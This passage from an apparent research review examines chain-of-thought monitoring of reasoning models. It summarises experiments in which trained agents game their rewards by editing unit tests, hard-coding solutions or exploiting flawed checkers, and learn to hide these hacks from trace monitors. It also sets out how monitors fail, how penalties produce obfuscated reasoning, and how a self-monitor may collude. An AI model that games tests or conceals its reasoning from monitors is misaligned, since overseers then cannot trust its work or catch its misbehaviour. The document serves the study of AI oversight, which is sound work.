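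Measuring the gap repeatedly makes it more likely that at least one sample will show a drop by chance. If the true gap is still 35 points, a sample of 20 hacks will show a gap of 15 points or less about 4% of the time. A developer who takes a fresh sample of 20 hacks at each of 20 checkpoints during training has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one such drop, even if the true gap stays the same throughout.

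Both calculations assume that the hacks are independent. Twenty hacks from the same faulty environment may be nearly identical and provide little more evidence than one. The monitor also adds some randomness, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same transcript.

It is better to collect more runs from tasks where the model is known to hack, and to keep those tasks the same before and after training, than to pool checkpoints. Pooling would also supply more hacks, but it would make any change over time harder to see.

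### Why a monitor can fail on an informative trace

Full-transcript recall can also fall while the evidence is still in the trace. Anwar and colleagues explain mathematically how this can happen for monitors that see the prompt and the trace. In some of their own training runs, traces became less informative without any penalty.

A trace can be informative about the output without being informative about misbehaviour. The total information that the trace carries about the output splits into two parts:

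I(A; C | X) = I(V; C | X) + I(A; C | V, X)

The first part on the right concerns whether the run contains misbehaviour, and the second concerns everything else about the output. A trace might predict a program's structure and variable names accurately yet fit a genuine solution and a hack equally well. The first part would then be zero, and the trace would be useless for catching the hack, even if the model needed the trace to write the program.

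*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a related failure in grade-school mathematics, with no monitor and no pressure on the trace. A model may need its trace to reach the right answer on a large problem, yet the trace may still show a wrong derivation. So even if a model needs its trace, a monitor may not learn the right thing from it.

A trace may contain some information about misbehaviour but not enough for a monitor to detect it accurately. Anwar and colleagues calculate the minimum needed when hacks and innocent runs are equally common, so that the monitor starts with one bit of uncertainty. An ideal monitor needs at least 0.12 bits from the trace to reach 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%. The last few points of accuracy require far more information per point than earlier ones, so a very accurate monitor can become less accurate after a modest loss of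 information.

If the trace does contain enough information, a real monitor can still fall short of the ideal in two ways. It has to infer from the trace what the model will do, and then judge whether doing so is misbehaviour. The paper calls the error in the inference the information gap (not to be confused with the monitor gap) and the error in the judgement the elicitation error. Together they limit how far the monitor can fall short:

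ideal accuracy − actual accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

Both errors are average divergences between the monitor's probabilities and the true ones. A combined error of 0.02, for example, allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. The formula gives only an upper limit on the shortfall, so a monitor with large errors may still do well.

The information gap is large if the model reasons in a private code, because the monitor can't predict the model's actions from the text, even though the model itself can use it. Elicitation error can occur when a monitor correctly predicts that the model will write `exit(0)` but doesn't recognise that this counts as a pass, or when it accepts a plausible excuse in the trace.

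Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, which they consider poor at encoded reasoning. They cite a 2025 study for this, so the judgement may not hold for the most capable models of 2026.

A full-transcript monitor sees the actions, so it doesn't have to predict them. For hacks that show in the output, the information gap should affect it much less, and most of its mistakes should be errors of judgement.

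The two errors have different remedies. Giving the monitor more capacity, more time to reason or a better prompt can reduce elicitation error. To reduce the information gap, a developer needs a monitor that predicts the model's behaviour better, and the best predictor is the model itself. Using a model to monitor its own traces removes the information gap, but Davies and Bearman warn that a monitor may collude with the model it watches.

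Harder tasks can also raise the elicitation error without any change in how openly the model reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail because the reasoning and the task are too difficult for it to judge. In its security test, a jury of language models fell short even with the reference answer. The paper acknowledges that domain experts or monitors with analysis tools might do better, and recommends reporting monitorability relative to a specified class of monitor.

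In a comparison before and after training, full-transcript recall may fall only because the model has moved on to harder tasks while the developer has kept the same monitor. Running a stronger monitor on the transcripts from both dates can reveal this if it restores the lost recall with the later reasoning traces but not with the actions alone.

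## Experiments that penalise incriminating reasoning

The most direct way to test how a penalty affects a reasoning trace is to train two agents on the same tasks and penalise the reasoning of only one. Baker and colleagues made this comparison separately from their frontier run, using a different agent, giving the monitor a different view of each run, and designing the tasks to make cheating easy to measure.

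### Tasks with editable tests

The agent was a non-frontier reasoning model, rewarded, as in the frontier run, for making all the unit tests in a codebase pass. In the frontier run, a standard safeguard stopped the agent from changing the tests or the testing framework. Here the researchers removed that safeguard and only told the agent in its prompt not to make such changes. They call these tasks honeypots because each offers a very simple hack that a program can detect.

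A mechanical check re-runs the original tests and labels the runs it catches "Cheating". The researchers inspected the runs and found that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily, so they judged the label good enough even though it misses other hacks.

The monitor was GPT-4o with the same prompt as in the frontier run. The prompt presents the agent as a student, and the monitor had to judge whether the student tried to edit the tests, skip them or hard-code part of the solution. This time Baker and colleagues gave the monitor only the agent's reasoning, so that their results would concern the reasoning alone. They note that a developer would more naturally include the actions too.

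The agent trained without a penalty cheated increasingly often, since rewriting a test is easier than repairing the code. By about halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly every cheating run, although the researchers had not retrained or adjusted it. Its recall rose because the agent more often openly stated that it would cheat. The fairest comparison for a penalised agent is therefore the unpenalised agent at the same point in training, not the penalised agent's own first checkpoint.

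### What the penalty changed

For the second agent, the researchers changed one condition of the reward so that a run had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. This agent produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a fairly high rate, and the monitor's recall on those runs fell to near zero.

In the paper's example, the trace looks like ordinary work. The agent considers a few ways to fix the problem, names functions it should look at and plans to double-check some details. It then changes a unit test so that the test passes trivially.

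A model might stop mentioning a hack once the hack has become routine, and the unpenalised agent is a useful control for this possibility. It cheated more often than the penalised agent, so it had more practice at editing tests, but it kept mentioning its hacks. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain why the penalised agent's traces stopped mentioning them. The penalty is the only difference the researchers introduced, so this is good evidence of obfuscation, in which training removed signs of cheating from the traces while the cheating continued. It is unclear whether the penalised agent still works out the hack in its activations, or whether the penalty favoured runs in which it edited a test with little deliberation of any kind.

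Baker and colleagues point out that, without the mechanical label, they could not have told that this agent was misbehaving.

### The same monitor as a filter

Comparing the two agents directly is a little unfair to the unpenalised one, because only the penalised agent benefited from the monitor. The researchers therefore also used the monitor to filter finished solutions through rejection sampling, in which the agent attempts a task up to 32 times, stopping when the monitor accepts an attempt.

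Early in training, the penalty was an improvement even by this test. The penalised agent solved more tasks genuinely, and its accepted solutions contained hacks no more often than those of the filtered, unpenalised agent. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of hacks among the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the unpenalised agent's share stayed low.

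An invented example shows why the filter helps one agent and not the other. Suppose 80% of the unpenalised agent's passing solutions are hacks, and the monitor catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions. Out of 1,000 passing solutions, it accepts 8 hacks and 190 honest ones, so filtering cuts the share of hacks from 80% to 4%. Suppose 40% of the penalised agent's passing solutions are hacks, but the monitor catches only 2% of them and still wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions. It then accepts 392 hacks and 570 honest solutions, so the share of hacks is 41%, about what it was before filtering. Filtering also made almost no difference to the penalised agent in the experiment.

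The unpenalised agent had a low rate of accepted hacks, but midway through training it often failed to get any solution accepted. The monitor must therefore have flagged nearly all of its attempts on many tasks. If a monitor rejects 90% of an agent's attempts at a task, the chance that it rejects 32 in a row is only about 3%. It has to reject about 98% of attempts for that chance to reach 50%.

That drawback is easier to manage than a hidden hack, because the developer knows which tasks have no accepted solution. Baker and colleagues call such drawbacks, which include slower or weaker models, a "monitorability tax" that developers may have to accept to keep traces informative.

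A developer with a reliable label for cheating could apply the penalty and stop training before hidden hacks become the norm. The researchers had such a label, which let them find the turning point. They expect labels to be unavailable as tasks and hacks become more complex, so they think it may be safer not to penalise the trace.

### No action-only score for the penalised agent

Baker and colleagues report no action-only score for the penalised agent in the main text or appendices. The comparison of 95% with 60% recall comes from the frontier run. The paper therefore shows a large monitor gap in one agent and a collapse of reasoning-only recall in another, but it doesn't show the gap closing over time in a single agent.

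An action-only monitor might well have caught the penalised agent. Baker and colleagues say that hacks this simple are possible only because the monitor looks at the agent's reasoning and not its actions. An edit to a test file is clearly visible in the agent's actions, and the first question in the monitor's prompt is whether the student edited the tests.

The change in the gap would have depended on how visible the hack is in the actions. Suppose a reasoning-only monitor has 99% recall on the unpenalised agent and 2% on the penalised one, and an action-only monitor catches 90% of the test edits by either agent. A full-transcript monitor would then beat the action-only monitor by about 9 points before the penalty and by almost nothing after it, though it would still catch about 90% of the edits. Reasoning-only recall minus action-only recall would go from +9 to −88 points. If the action-only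 monitor caught only half of the edits, the full-transcript monitor's advantage would fall from about 49 points to almost none. The traces change by the same amount in both cases, but a developer could easily overlook a 9-point drop on a small sample.

The experiment also covers the kind of hack for which a trace matters least. Editing a test takes little planning, so an agent can do it without discussing it, and the edit is easy to see. Baker and colleagues suggest that more complex hacks may be much harder to keep out of the trace, because the agent may need to reason about them explicitly. Those are also the hacks that an action-only monitor is most likely to miss. Baker and colleagues don't expect this protection to last, since larger models can do more computation in their activations for each word they write.

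### Three environments with smaller models

Anwar and colleagues ran a similar comparison on smaller, openly available models. Their agents were two models from the Qwen2.5 family with 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen2.5 model of the same size served as a reasoning-only monitor that also saw the prompt. They used three environments, each with a flaw in its reward:

- **MBPP** consists of short Python problems. The agent sees two test cases and earns the reward for passing them, and a hidden third test shows whether its solution is general. The researchers first fine-tuned the agent on a small set of hacky solutions so that it would try both approaches.
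- **BigMath** consists of mathematics problems that Llama3-8B, a model slightly larger than the agents, solved in fewer than 10% of its attempts. The checker accepts the correct answer or any negative number. The agent's prompt hints that negative answers earn more.
- **Lean4** asks the agent to translate a mathematical statement into Lean 4, a formal language that a computer can check. The agent earns the reward if its translation compiles, so a theorem that merely asserts "True" will do. A language-model judge decides whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original.

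In each environment, the researchers compared the flawed task reward alone with two extended versions. The first adds a reward for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. The second also rewards mutual information between the trace and the output, as explained below. In MBPP, passing the visible tests adds 1 point, an unflagged trace adds 1 and a flagged trace subtracts 1. A hack that the trace announces therefore scores 0, less than the 1 point for an honest failure that the monitor doesn't flag. But a hack that the trace doesn't mention scores 2, the same as a real solution.

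The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps. The hacking rate is the share of outputs that earn the task reward without being correct, and the true pass rate is the share that are correct. Monitor accuracy is the share of runs that the monitor classifies correctly. The last column is the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything, which equals 100% minus the hacking rate.

| Environment and reward | Hacking rate | True pass rate | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if it never flagged |
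|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, task only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| MBPP, task + monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| MBPP, task + monitor + mutual information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| BigMath, task only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| BigMath, task + monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| BigMath, task + monitor + mutual information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean4, task only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
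| Lean4, task + monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean4, task + monitor + mutual information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.2% |

The MBPP experiment comes closest to reproducing the result of Baker and colleagues. With the task reward alone, the agent almost always hacked, and its traces revealed it. With the monitor reward added, the agent hacked less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 steps, then went back to hacking with traces that the monitor did not flag. By the end, the monitor was almost useless, although the agent still hacked less than the one trained without the monitor reward.

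In the other two environments, the monitor already performed poorly before training penalised the trace. Under the task reward alone, agents learned to write what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. Adding the monitor reward made this worse. It also did little to reduce hacking in BigMath, and in Lean4 the hacking rate rose from 85% to 98%. A possible reason is that the Lean4 monitor also flags honest work, so the penalty discourages honest attempts too. Even for an agent trained on the correct reward, which hacked in only 7% of runs, the monitor misjudged 21% of runs, so at least 14% of all runs were false alarms.

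### Accuracy and recall

Monitor accuracy mixes recall with the false-positive rate, in proportions that depend on how often the agent hacks:

accuracy = hacking rate × recall + (1 − hacking rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)

If the accuracy scores use the same labels as the hacking rates, this formula puts limits on recall. In MBPP without the monitor reward, recall must be between 92% and 97%. With the reward, the monitor's accuracy is within half a point of what it would score by never flagging anything, which suggests recall close to zero. Recall could be higher only if the monitor also flagged many runs without hacking, which is unlikely after training that rewarded unflagged traces. In BigMath, the monitor reward reduced recall from about 32% to between 3% and 7%. In Lean4, recall with the monitor reward was below 1%.

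The formula makes the high scores for agents trained with the mutual-information reward look less impressive. In BigMath, the monitor's accuracy was 94.3%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have scored 98.7%. So few hacks remained that accuracy is almost no guide to whether the monitor could catch them. In Lean4, the monitor did much worse than one that never flags, so it must have raised many false alarms. The mutual-information reward clearly reduced hacking, but showing that it also kept the remaining hacks visible in the trace would require the monitor's recall on those hacks.

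Anwar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini score the traces for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4, using the method of Emmons and colleagues. Under the mutual-information reward, coverage was 2.6 in MBPP, 3.3 in BigMath and 2.5 in Lean4, higher in each case than under the other two rewards. These scores are better evidence that the reward made the traces more informative, because they don't depend on how many hacks remained.

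A developer who watched only these same scores and the length of the traces would have thought that the monitor reward was making the penalised models easier to monitor. Adding that reward raised coverage from 0.8 to 1.7 in MBPP and from 2.1 to 3.3 in BigMath, while the monitor's recall collapsed. Legibility was close to the maximum everywhere, and in MBPP the agents with the monitor reward also wrote the longest traces.

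### Rewarding a link between the trace and the output

The mutual-information reward favours traces from which one could predict the output. The agent makes 16 attempts at each problem. For each attempt, the reward compares the probability of the output after its own trace with its average probability after all 16 traces:

score = log p(output | its own trace) − log (average of p(output | trace) over the 16 traces)

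If the traces are so general that any of them would suit any output, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero. If an output has probability 0.4 after its own trace and 0.02 after each of the other fifteen, the average is about 0.044 and the score is about 2.2. The researchers divide the score by the length of the output, then scale and cap it before adding it to the other rewards. The calculation needs no labels for hacking, so a developer could use it without knowing what hacks to expect.

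The reward worked well in these environments, although a link to the output doesn't guarantee a link to misbehaviour. Compared with agents trained on the correct reward, the agents had true pass rates within 7 points in MBPP, within 5 points in BigMath and 11 points lower in Lean4.

An agent could also raise its score by copying the output into the trace, which would affect the comparison between monitors because a reasoning-only monitor would then see the output too. In Lean4, 53% of the traces written under this reward contained the complete final output, compared with none from agents trained on the correct reward. Deleting the copied passages barely changed monitor accuracy in Lean4, from 51.2% to 51.6%, and changed it by at most 1.5 points in the other environments. Copying therefore doesn't explain the results. In Lean4, the agent seems to use its trace to draft the theorem and sometimes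 corrects the draft before answering.

The main pattern held for Gemma-4-12B-IT, a model from another family. On Lean4, it hacked in about 6% of runs at the start of training. By the end, it hacked in 83% of runs with the task reward alone, and monitor accuracy was 17%. With the monitor reward added, it hacked in 98% of runs and monitor accuracy was 2%. With the mutual-information reward added as well, it hacked in 18% of runs and monitor accuracy was 51%.

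The outcome was less predictable when the researchers repeated the BigMath experiment with a Llama monitor and a prompt that described the flaw in the checker. Two of the three training runs with the monitor reward remained mostly honest. In the third, the model came to hack in nearly every attempt, and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. All three runs used the same rewards and monitor, so chance differences in training decided whether the penalty produced honest work or hidden hacking. A developer who tried the penalty in a single training run could easily draw the wrong conclusion about its effect.

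Anwar and colleagues report no action-only monitor for these results, so they don't measure a monitor gap either. Many of the hacks would be easy to see in the output. For example, a theorem that asserts only "True" is not a translation of a problem about prime numbers, and a function that handles just two listed inputs is not a general solution. Hacks on BigMath are harder to spot because a negative answer may be correct, and a monitor can't tell whether it is unless it can solve the problem. Telling the monitor about the flaw would help it recognise a suspicious pattern across many answers, but not judge each one.

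### Rewards that pull against each other

A penalty is probably more likely to lead to honest work when honest work can earn the full reward. In MBPP, the agent can earn it by writing a general solution and describing it truthfully, which satisfies the tests, the monitor and the mutual-information term. Anwar and colleagues built a fourth environment, in which the agent had to solve simple equations with one unknown. It earned extra reward when the monitor read its trace and predicted a wrong answer, so clear and correct working forfeited that extra reward.

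A 3-billion-parameter model solved nearly all of the equations when only correct answers counted. With the extra reward, the monitor rejected almost every trace, and the model's accuracy fell to about 60%. The model had started to leave out written steps and do them in its activations, sometimes incorrectly. Its responses shrank from about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 100. The 7-billion-parameter model could mislead the monitor and still get a high task reward. This fits the distinction between tasks for which a model needs its trace and tasks for which it merely tends to use one. A small model can need a trace to solve the same equations that a larger model can solve without one.

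The mutual-information reward helped less here than in MBPP. With the original monitor prompt, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the larger model's traces. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the rewards, which forces the model to give up on at least one of them.

However, conflict can't fully explain hidden hacking. Agents trained on the correct reward solved 78% of the MBPP problems, so full reward could be earned honestly on most of them. The agent with the monitor reward still hacked in 72% of its runs. It had seen examples of hacky code before reinforcement learning began, and a silent hack earned the same reward as an honest solution, so the reward gave it no reason to switch. On problems that the agent can't solve, the incentive to hack is stronger, because a silent hack is the only way to earn full reward.

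These experiments also change how well the agents do their tasks, which makes it harder to isolate the effect on the traces. In MBPP, the true pass rate ranges from 3% to 71% depending on the reward. A trace that accompanies a correct solution differs from one that accompanies a failed attempt, even if the model is equally open in both, so a fair comparison of rewards would hold task accuracy constant. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues study how a range of training incentives affects monitorability, which they measure by whether a monitor can use the reasoning to predict a key latent variable that it can't observe directly. This measure doesn't require the model to misbehave often, but it doesn't subtract what a monitor could learn from the actions, so it doesn't measure the monitor gap.

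## Training that changes reasoning without penalising it

Developers train reasoning models largely with rewards that don't depend on the content of the reasoning trace, but this training still changes the trace. Some rewards leave a monitor with less evidence, much as penalising the reasoning would, and others leave it with more. Most of the experiments use a reasoning-only monitor and report no action-only score, so they don't measure the gap between the two.

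### How a reward on outputs reaches the trace

Suppose a model writes a trace *c* and then an output *y*, and a grader that sees only the output gives it a reward *R(y)*. Since reinforcement learning adjusts the whole attempt, what matters for a trace is the average reward of the outputs that follow it:

V(c) = average of R(y) over the outputs the model writes after c

Training favours traces with a high V.

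A hypothetical coding agent hacks its tests and then writes a message to the user. The tests always pass, but the grader gives a reward of 0 instead of 1 if the message admits the hack. The agent admits the hack 60% of the time when its reasoning trace plans it openly, and 10% of the time when the trace doesn't mention it. Traces that plan the hack openly therefore earn 0.4 on average, and traces that don't mention it earn 0.9. Training then favours leaving the hack out of the trace, even though the grader never reads the trace. If the grader checked only the tests, both kinds of trace would earn 1 and training would favour neither.

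This is one of the two routes described in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. The other runs through the weights that the trace and the output share, and it stays open even if the developer applies the reward only to the words of the output. An update that changes the probability of an output also changes the probability of a trace, by approximately

change in log p(c) ≈ step size × advantage × (∇ log p(c) · ∇ log p(y | c))

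Each gradient (∇) is the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable. Their product is large and positive if the same change would make both texts more probable, which is likely when both contain sentences about the same hack. Training the model not to write "I skipped the failing test" to the user therefore also makes that sentence less likely in its reasoning trace.

An output reward can change the reasoning trace by reinforcing the trace's words directly, or by changing weights that produce both the trace and the output. Withholding the reward from the trace's words would prevent only the direct effect. Producing the trace with separate weights would prevent the indirect effect, but the direct one would remain if those weights still learned from the output reward. Both effects were possible when Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 with a helpfulness score that covered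 only the final summary, though there was no particular reason for that score to penalise candour.

The effect is probably strongest when the output is prose that resembles the reasoning trace. If an agent's only output is a code patch, the output has less in common with the trace, and a plan stated openly in the trace does less to make the patch look suspicious.

### Flawed rewards that leave the trace alone

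A reward for passing tests neither penalises a model for stating its plan openly nor requires it to do so. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while its reasoning traces contain too little information about the shortcuts it uses. This fits the finding by Anwar and colleagues that agents trained on the task reward alone could learn to write genuine-looking reasoning before a hack.

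*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested the wider assumption that rewarding correct answers produces useful traces. It examines whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and whether the important steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. Its results across a range of tasks suggest that outcome rewards alone ensure neither. We would expect this if a model can reach the same answer with or without a clear explanation, since both traces then have the same V.

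*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes a more misleading kind of trace. On a task with a word limit, models trained with a flawed reward wrote outputs up to three times longer than allowed, while their traces were mainly about staying within the limit. The study's highest monitorability score was 0.34 out of 1, for gpt-oss-120b on this task. The score is g-mean², so if the monitor raised no false alarms, it caught roughly a third of the hacks. Monitors did better when the trace was long and included a draft of the output.

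Such a trace leads a monitor towards the wrong conclusion, so it would be obfuscating even in Baker and colleagues' narrow sense. However, a program that counts the words in the output would catch every violation. A reasoning-only monitor would do much worse than an action-only one here, while a full-transcript monitor should do about as well as the action-only one, unless reading the trace leads it to skip the count.

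### When reinforcement learning makes traces more revealing

Training on verifiable tasks can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, two small models that already wrote long traces, rewarding only task accuracy and format. Separate 800-step runs each used one domain (mathematics, code, science, or instruction following, where the response must satisfy stated constraints), and further runs mixed these domains.

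Most of the monitorability tests inserted a hint into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. A monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then judged from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models on the science and code tests and some of the general ones.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
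|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best checkpoint of the first 300 steps, so chance variation inflates them and later figures are less likely to exceed them. The averages also hide some losses. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code and on tests of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

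Instruction-following data made traces easier to monitor even when it came last in training. After 600 steps on the other domains and 600 on instruction following, peak monitorability was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for runs without that data. The two-stage runs were 400 steps longer, but late training on other data brought such small gains that the extra steps are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Better task performance didn't explain the difference either, since the smaller model's traces became easier to monitor when it trained only on instruction following, even though it became much worse at its tasks.

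Xiong and colleagues link the gains to the model's responses becoming less varied. Checkpoints with less varied responses tended to be more monitorable, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. Monitorability also rose with the model's attention to the prompt while writing its trace and answer, but fell with its attention to the trace while writing the answer.

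That last result is a reason for caution about the gains. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often without relying more on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn of "a false sense of monitorability" for this reason. As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and tested whether the answer changed with it. This measure agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but the agreement was less consistent outside mathematics for the smaller model.

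Monitorability also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. In 400-step runs on mathematics with the smaller model, average monitorability reached 0.39 with easy problems but only 0.21 with problems that the model solved in at most half of its attempts, probably because correct answers to hard problems were too rare for training to settle on a consistent way of reasoning. Doubling the maximum response length during training, from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, reduced monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer thinking tends to be more monitorable, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model thinks rather than the response limit during training.

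On harder test questions, the models also revealed less about the hints. This is consistent with the argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the trace, because that argument concerns long chains of steps, and adopting an answer from the prompt takes almost no steps. A model that can't solve a problem can use the hint and write an inconclusive derivation around it.

### Training for shorter reasoning

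Developers have reason to shorten traces, because every token takes time and money to generate. A length penalty slightly reduces the reward for each sentence in the trace, regardless of its content. Training might therefore remove the sentences that contribute least to a correct answer, which may well include an admission such as "the user's guess points to B".

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three methods. ThinkPrune cuts off each attempt at a fixed length and rewards it if it has reached the correct answer by then, so an attempt already within the limit gains nothing by getting shorter. L1 states a target length in the prompt and deducts reward for missing it in either direction. A group length penalty compares the lengths of correct attempts at the same problem. If the attempts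 in a group range from 400 to 2,400 tokens, a correct attempt gets a bonus of 0.5 at 400 tokens, nothing at 1,400 and a deduction of 0.5 at 2,400, before the developer scales these amounts.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. This gave 15 trained settings, counting the three budgets for L1 separately. They then used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a reasoning-only monitor to check for two kinds of influence on the models' answers.

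In the sycophancy test, the model helped a user with a decision after seeing evidence of the user's views, such as emails or browsing history. After training, no model's g-mean² was more than 0.08 below its original value, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces typically began by summarising the user's profile and connecting it to the answer.

The medical test added to each question a sentence that supported a wrong option, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured it. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with its smallest budget of 512 tokens, which lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

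The size of these losses depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length than on how long the traces still were. With the smallest budget, Olmo3-7B still wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer who sets one minimum trace length for all models could therefore miss the problem.

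The compressed traces hid the suggestion's influence in two ways. The monitor judged that the trace had ignored the suggestion in 40% of Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested wrong answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the suggestion but presented it as confirmation of its own clinical argument, in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A search for any mention of the colleagues would find the second kind, but a monitor asked what caused the answer can easily accept the clinical argument.

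Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by asking whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions:

gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer predicts 70% of answers without the trace and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. This gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but mostly because the models had become less consistent. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, no explanation can help an observer predict its answer more than 60% of the time.

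In their diabetes test, the original Olmo3-7B said yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the middle budget, the traces still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but the model said yes for only about half of the prediabetic patients and for a quarter of those with normal glucose. The gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A developer who measured only this gain might suspect concealment, but the main change was that the model no longer applied its stated rule reliably.

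The results are reassuring about moderate length pressure, but the study doesn't cover complex tasks with tools. Planning a hack in a large codebase may take many more sentences than the one needed to admit an outside influence. Earlier results on length penalties were mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a study by Kaufmann and colleagues in which penalising traces above a fixed length reduced monitorability in toy tasks. They also cite MacDermott and colleagues, who found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although their models learned to hack the reward by reasoning in Chinese. A monitor that reads Chinese might have followed those traces easily.

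A trace can also disappear without any reward for brevity. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) shows that fine-tuning a reasoning model on ordinary examples that contain no traces can quickly stop it from producing complete ones. Final-answer scores largely fail to reveal the loss. The severity of the collapse depends on how the training data represents the missing reasoning, and leaving selected parts of the text out of the training signal preserves much of the reasoning. Developers can easily detect the problem by counting empty or incomplete traces, which requires no monitor.

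### Models that compute more between words

Looped models are designed to do more of their reasoning in their activations, which can include steps that another model would have to write out. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and by default passes each word through them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. Eight passes give 384. Looped models have become a more pressing concern because OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which some have speculated is a looped model.

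Wang and colleagues' main comparison varies the number of passes in finished models, without further training. In five of their tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as a user's guess, and the monitor had to judge whether the trace revealed that the model had relied on it. When the prompt also told Ouro-1.4B-Thinking to conceal its use of the guess, between four and eight passes its reasoning-only score fell from 41% to 24% in science and from 54% to 44% in engineering. The score fell by more in logic, but showed no consistent decline on the health and safety questions.

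The models changed how they presented the guess. Their traces had not become systematically shorter, and changes in their success rates didn't explain the declines. In one logic puzzle, the trace with four passes mentioned the guess 22 times, often as the target to reach. With six passes it mentioned the guess six times, as a check on the model's own work, and with eight passes it didn't mention it at all. These declines occurred when the prompt asked for concealment, so the extra computation seems to have helped the models follow that instruction, but it didn't make them conceal the guess without being asked.

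Comparing different models gives no sign that looping generally makes them harder to monitor. Without instructions to conceal, the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81%, above the 67% to 77% of ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models also differ in training data and abilities, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture. Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and colleagues, who found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in a particular setting.

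Tests of outputs alone could miss such a change. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), researchers have so far reported the safety of looped models' final outputs, and Ouro's outputs become safer with more passes. A model could therefore score better on a standard safety test while revealing less in its trace when asked to conceal something.

### Two meanings of "benign"

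People may call a change in the trace benign because training gave the model no incentive to conceal anything, or because the change doesn't make oversight worse. These are separate claims. The first is true if leaving out an incriminating sentence raises the model's reward no more than leaving out any other sentence of the same length. The second is true if monitors still catch the same share of misbehaviour.

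When compression removes information from a trace, it weakens the monitor even though training did not reward concealment. L1 with a budget of 512 tokens was rewarded only for brevity and correct answers, yet the monitor missed more of the misleading suggestions. Trace collapse is similar, because the model merely imitates examples without reasoning. On the sycophancy test, moderate length training neither rewarded concealment nor weakened the monitor. A penalty on outputs can do both, even if the developer only wanted polite or harmless answers. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that training on documents about monitoring reduced what traces revealed, even without any reward.

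The remaining text can be an unreliable guide even when a model has no incentive to hide what influenced it. Qwen3-4B had no such incentive, but its compressed traces still presented the colleagues' influence as independent agreement.

When a model leaves reasoning out of its trace, the loss of oversight depends on what the model can do without writing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* accepts unwritten reasoning if tests show that the model can't carry out the dangerous task without its trace. The tests must also prevent the model from reasoning in its answer instead. By this standard, leaving out routine arithmetic poses little problem, but a model that can plan a dangerous action without writing the plan down does pose one, whether or not training encouraged it to leave reasoning out.

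### Effects on the action-only score

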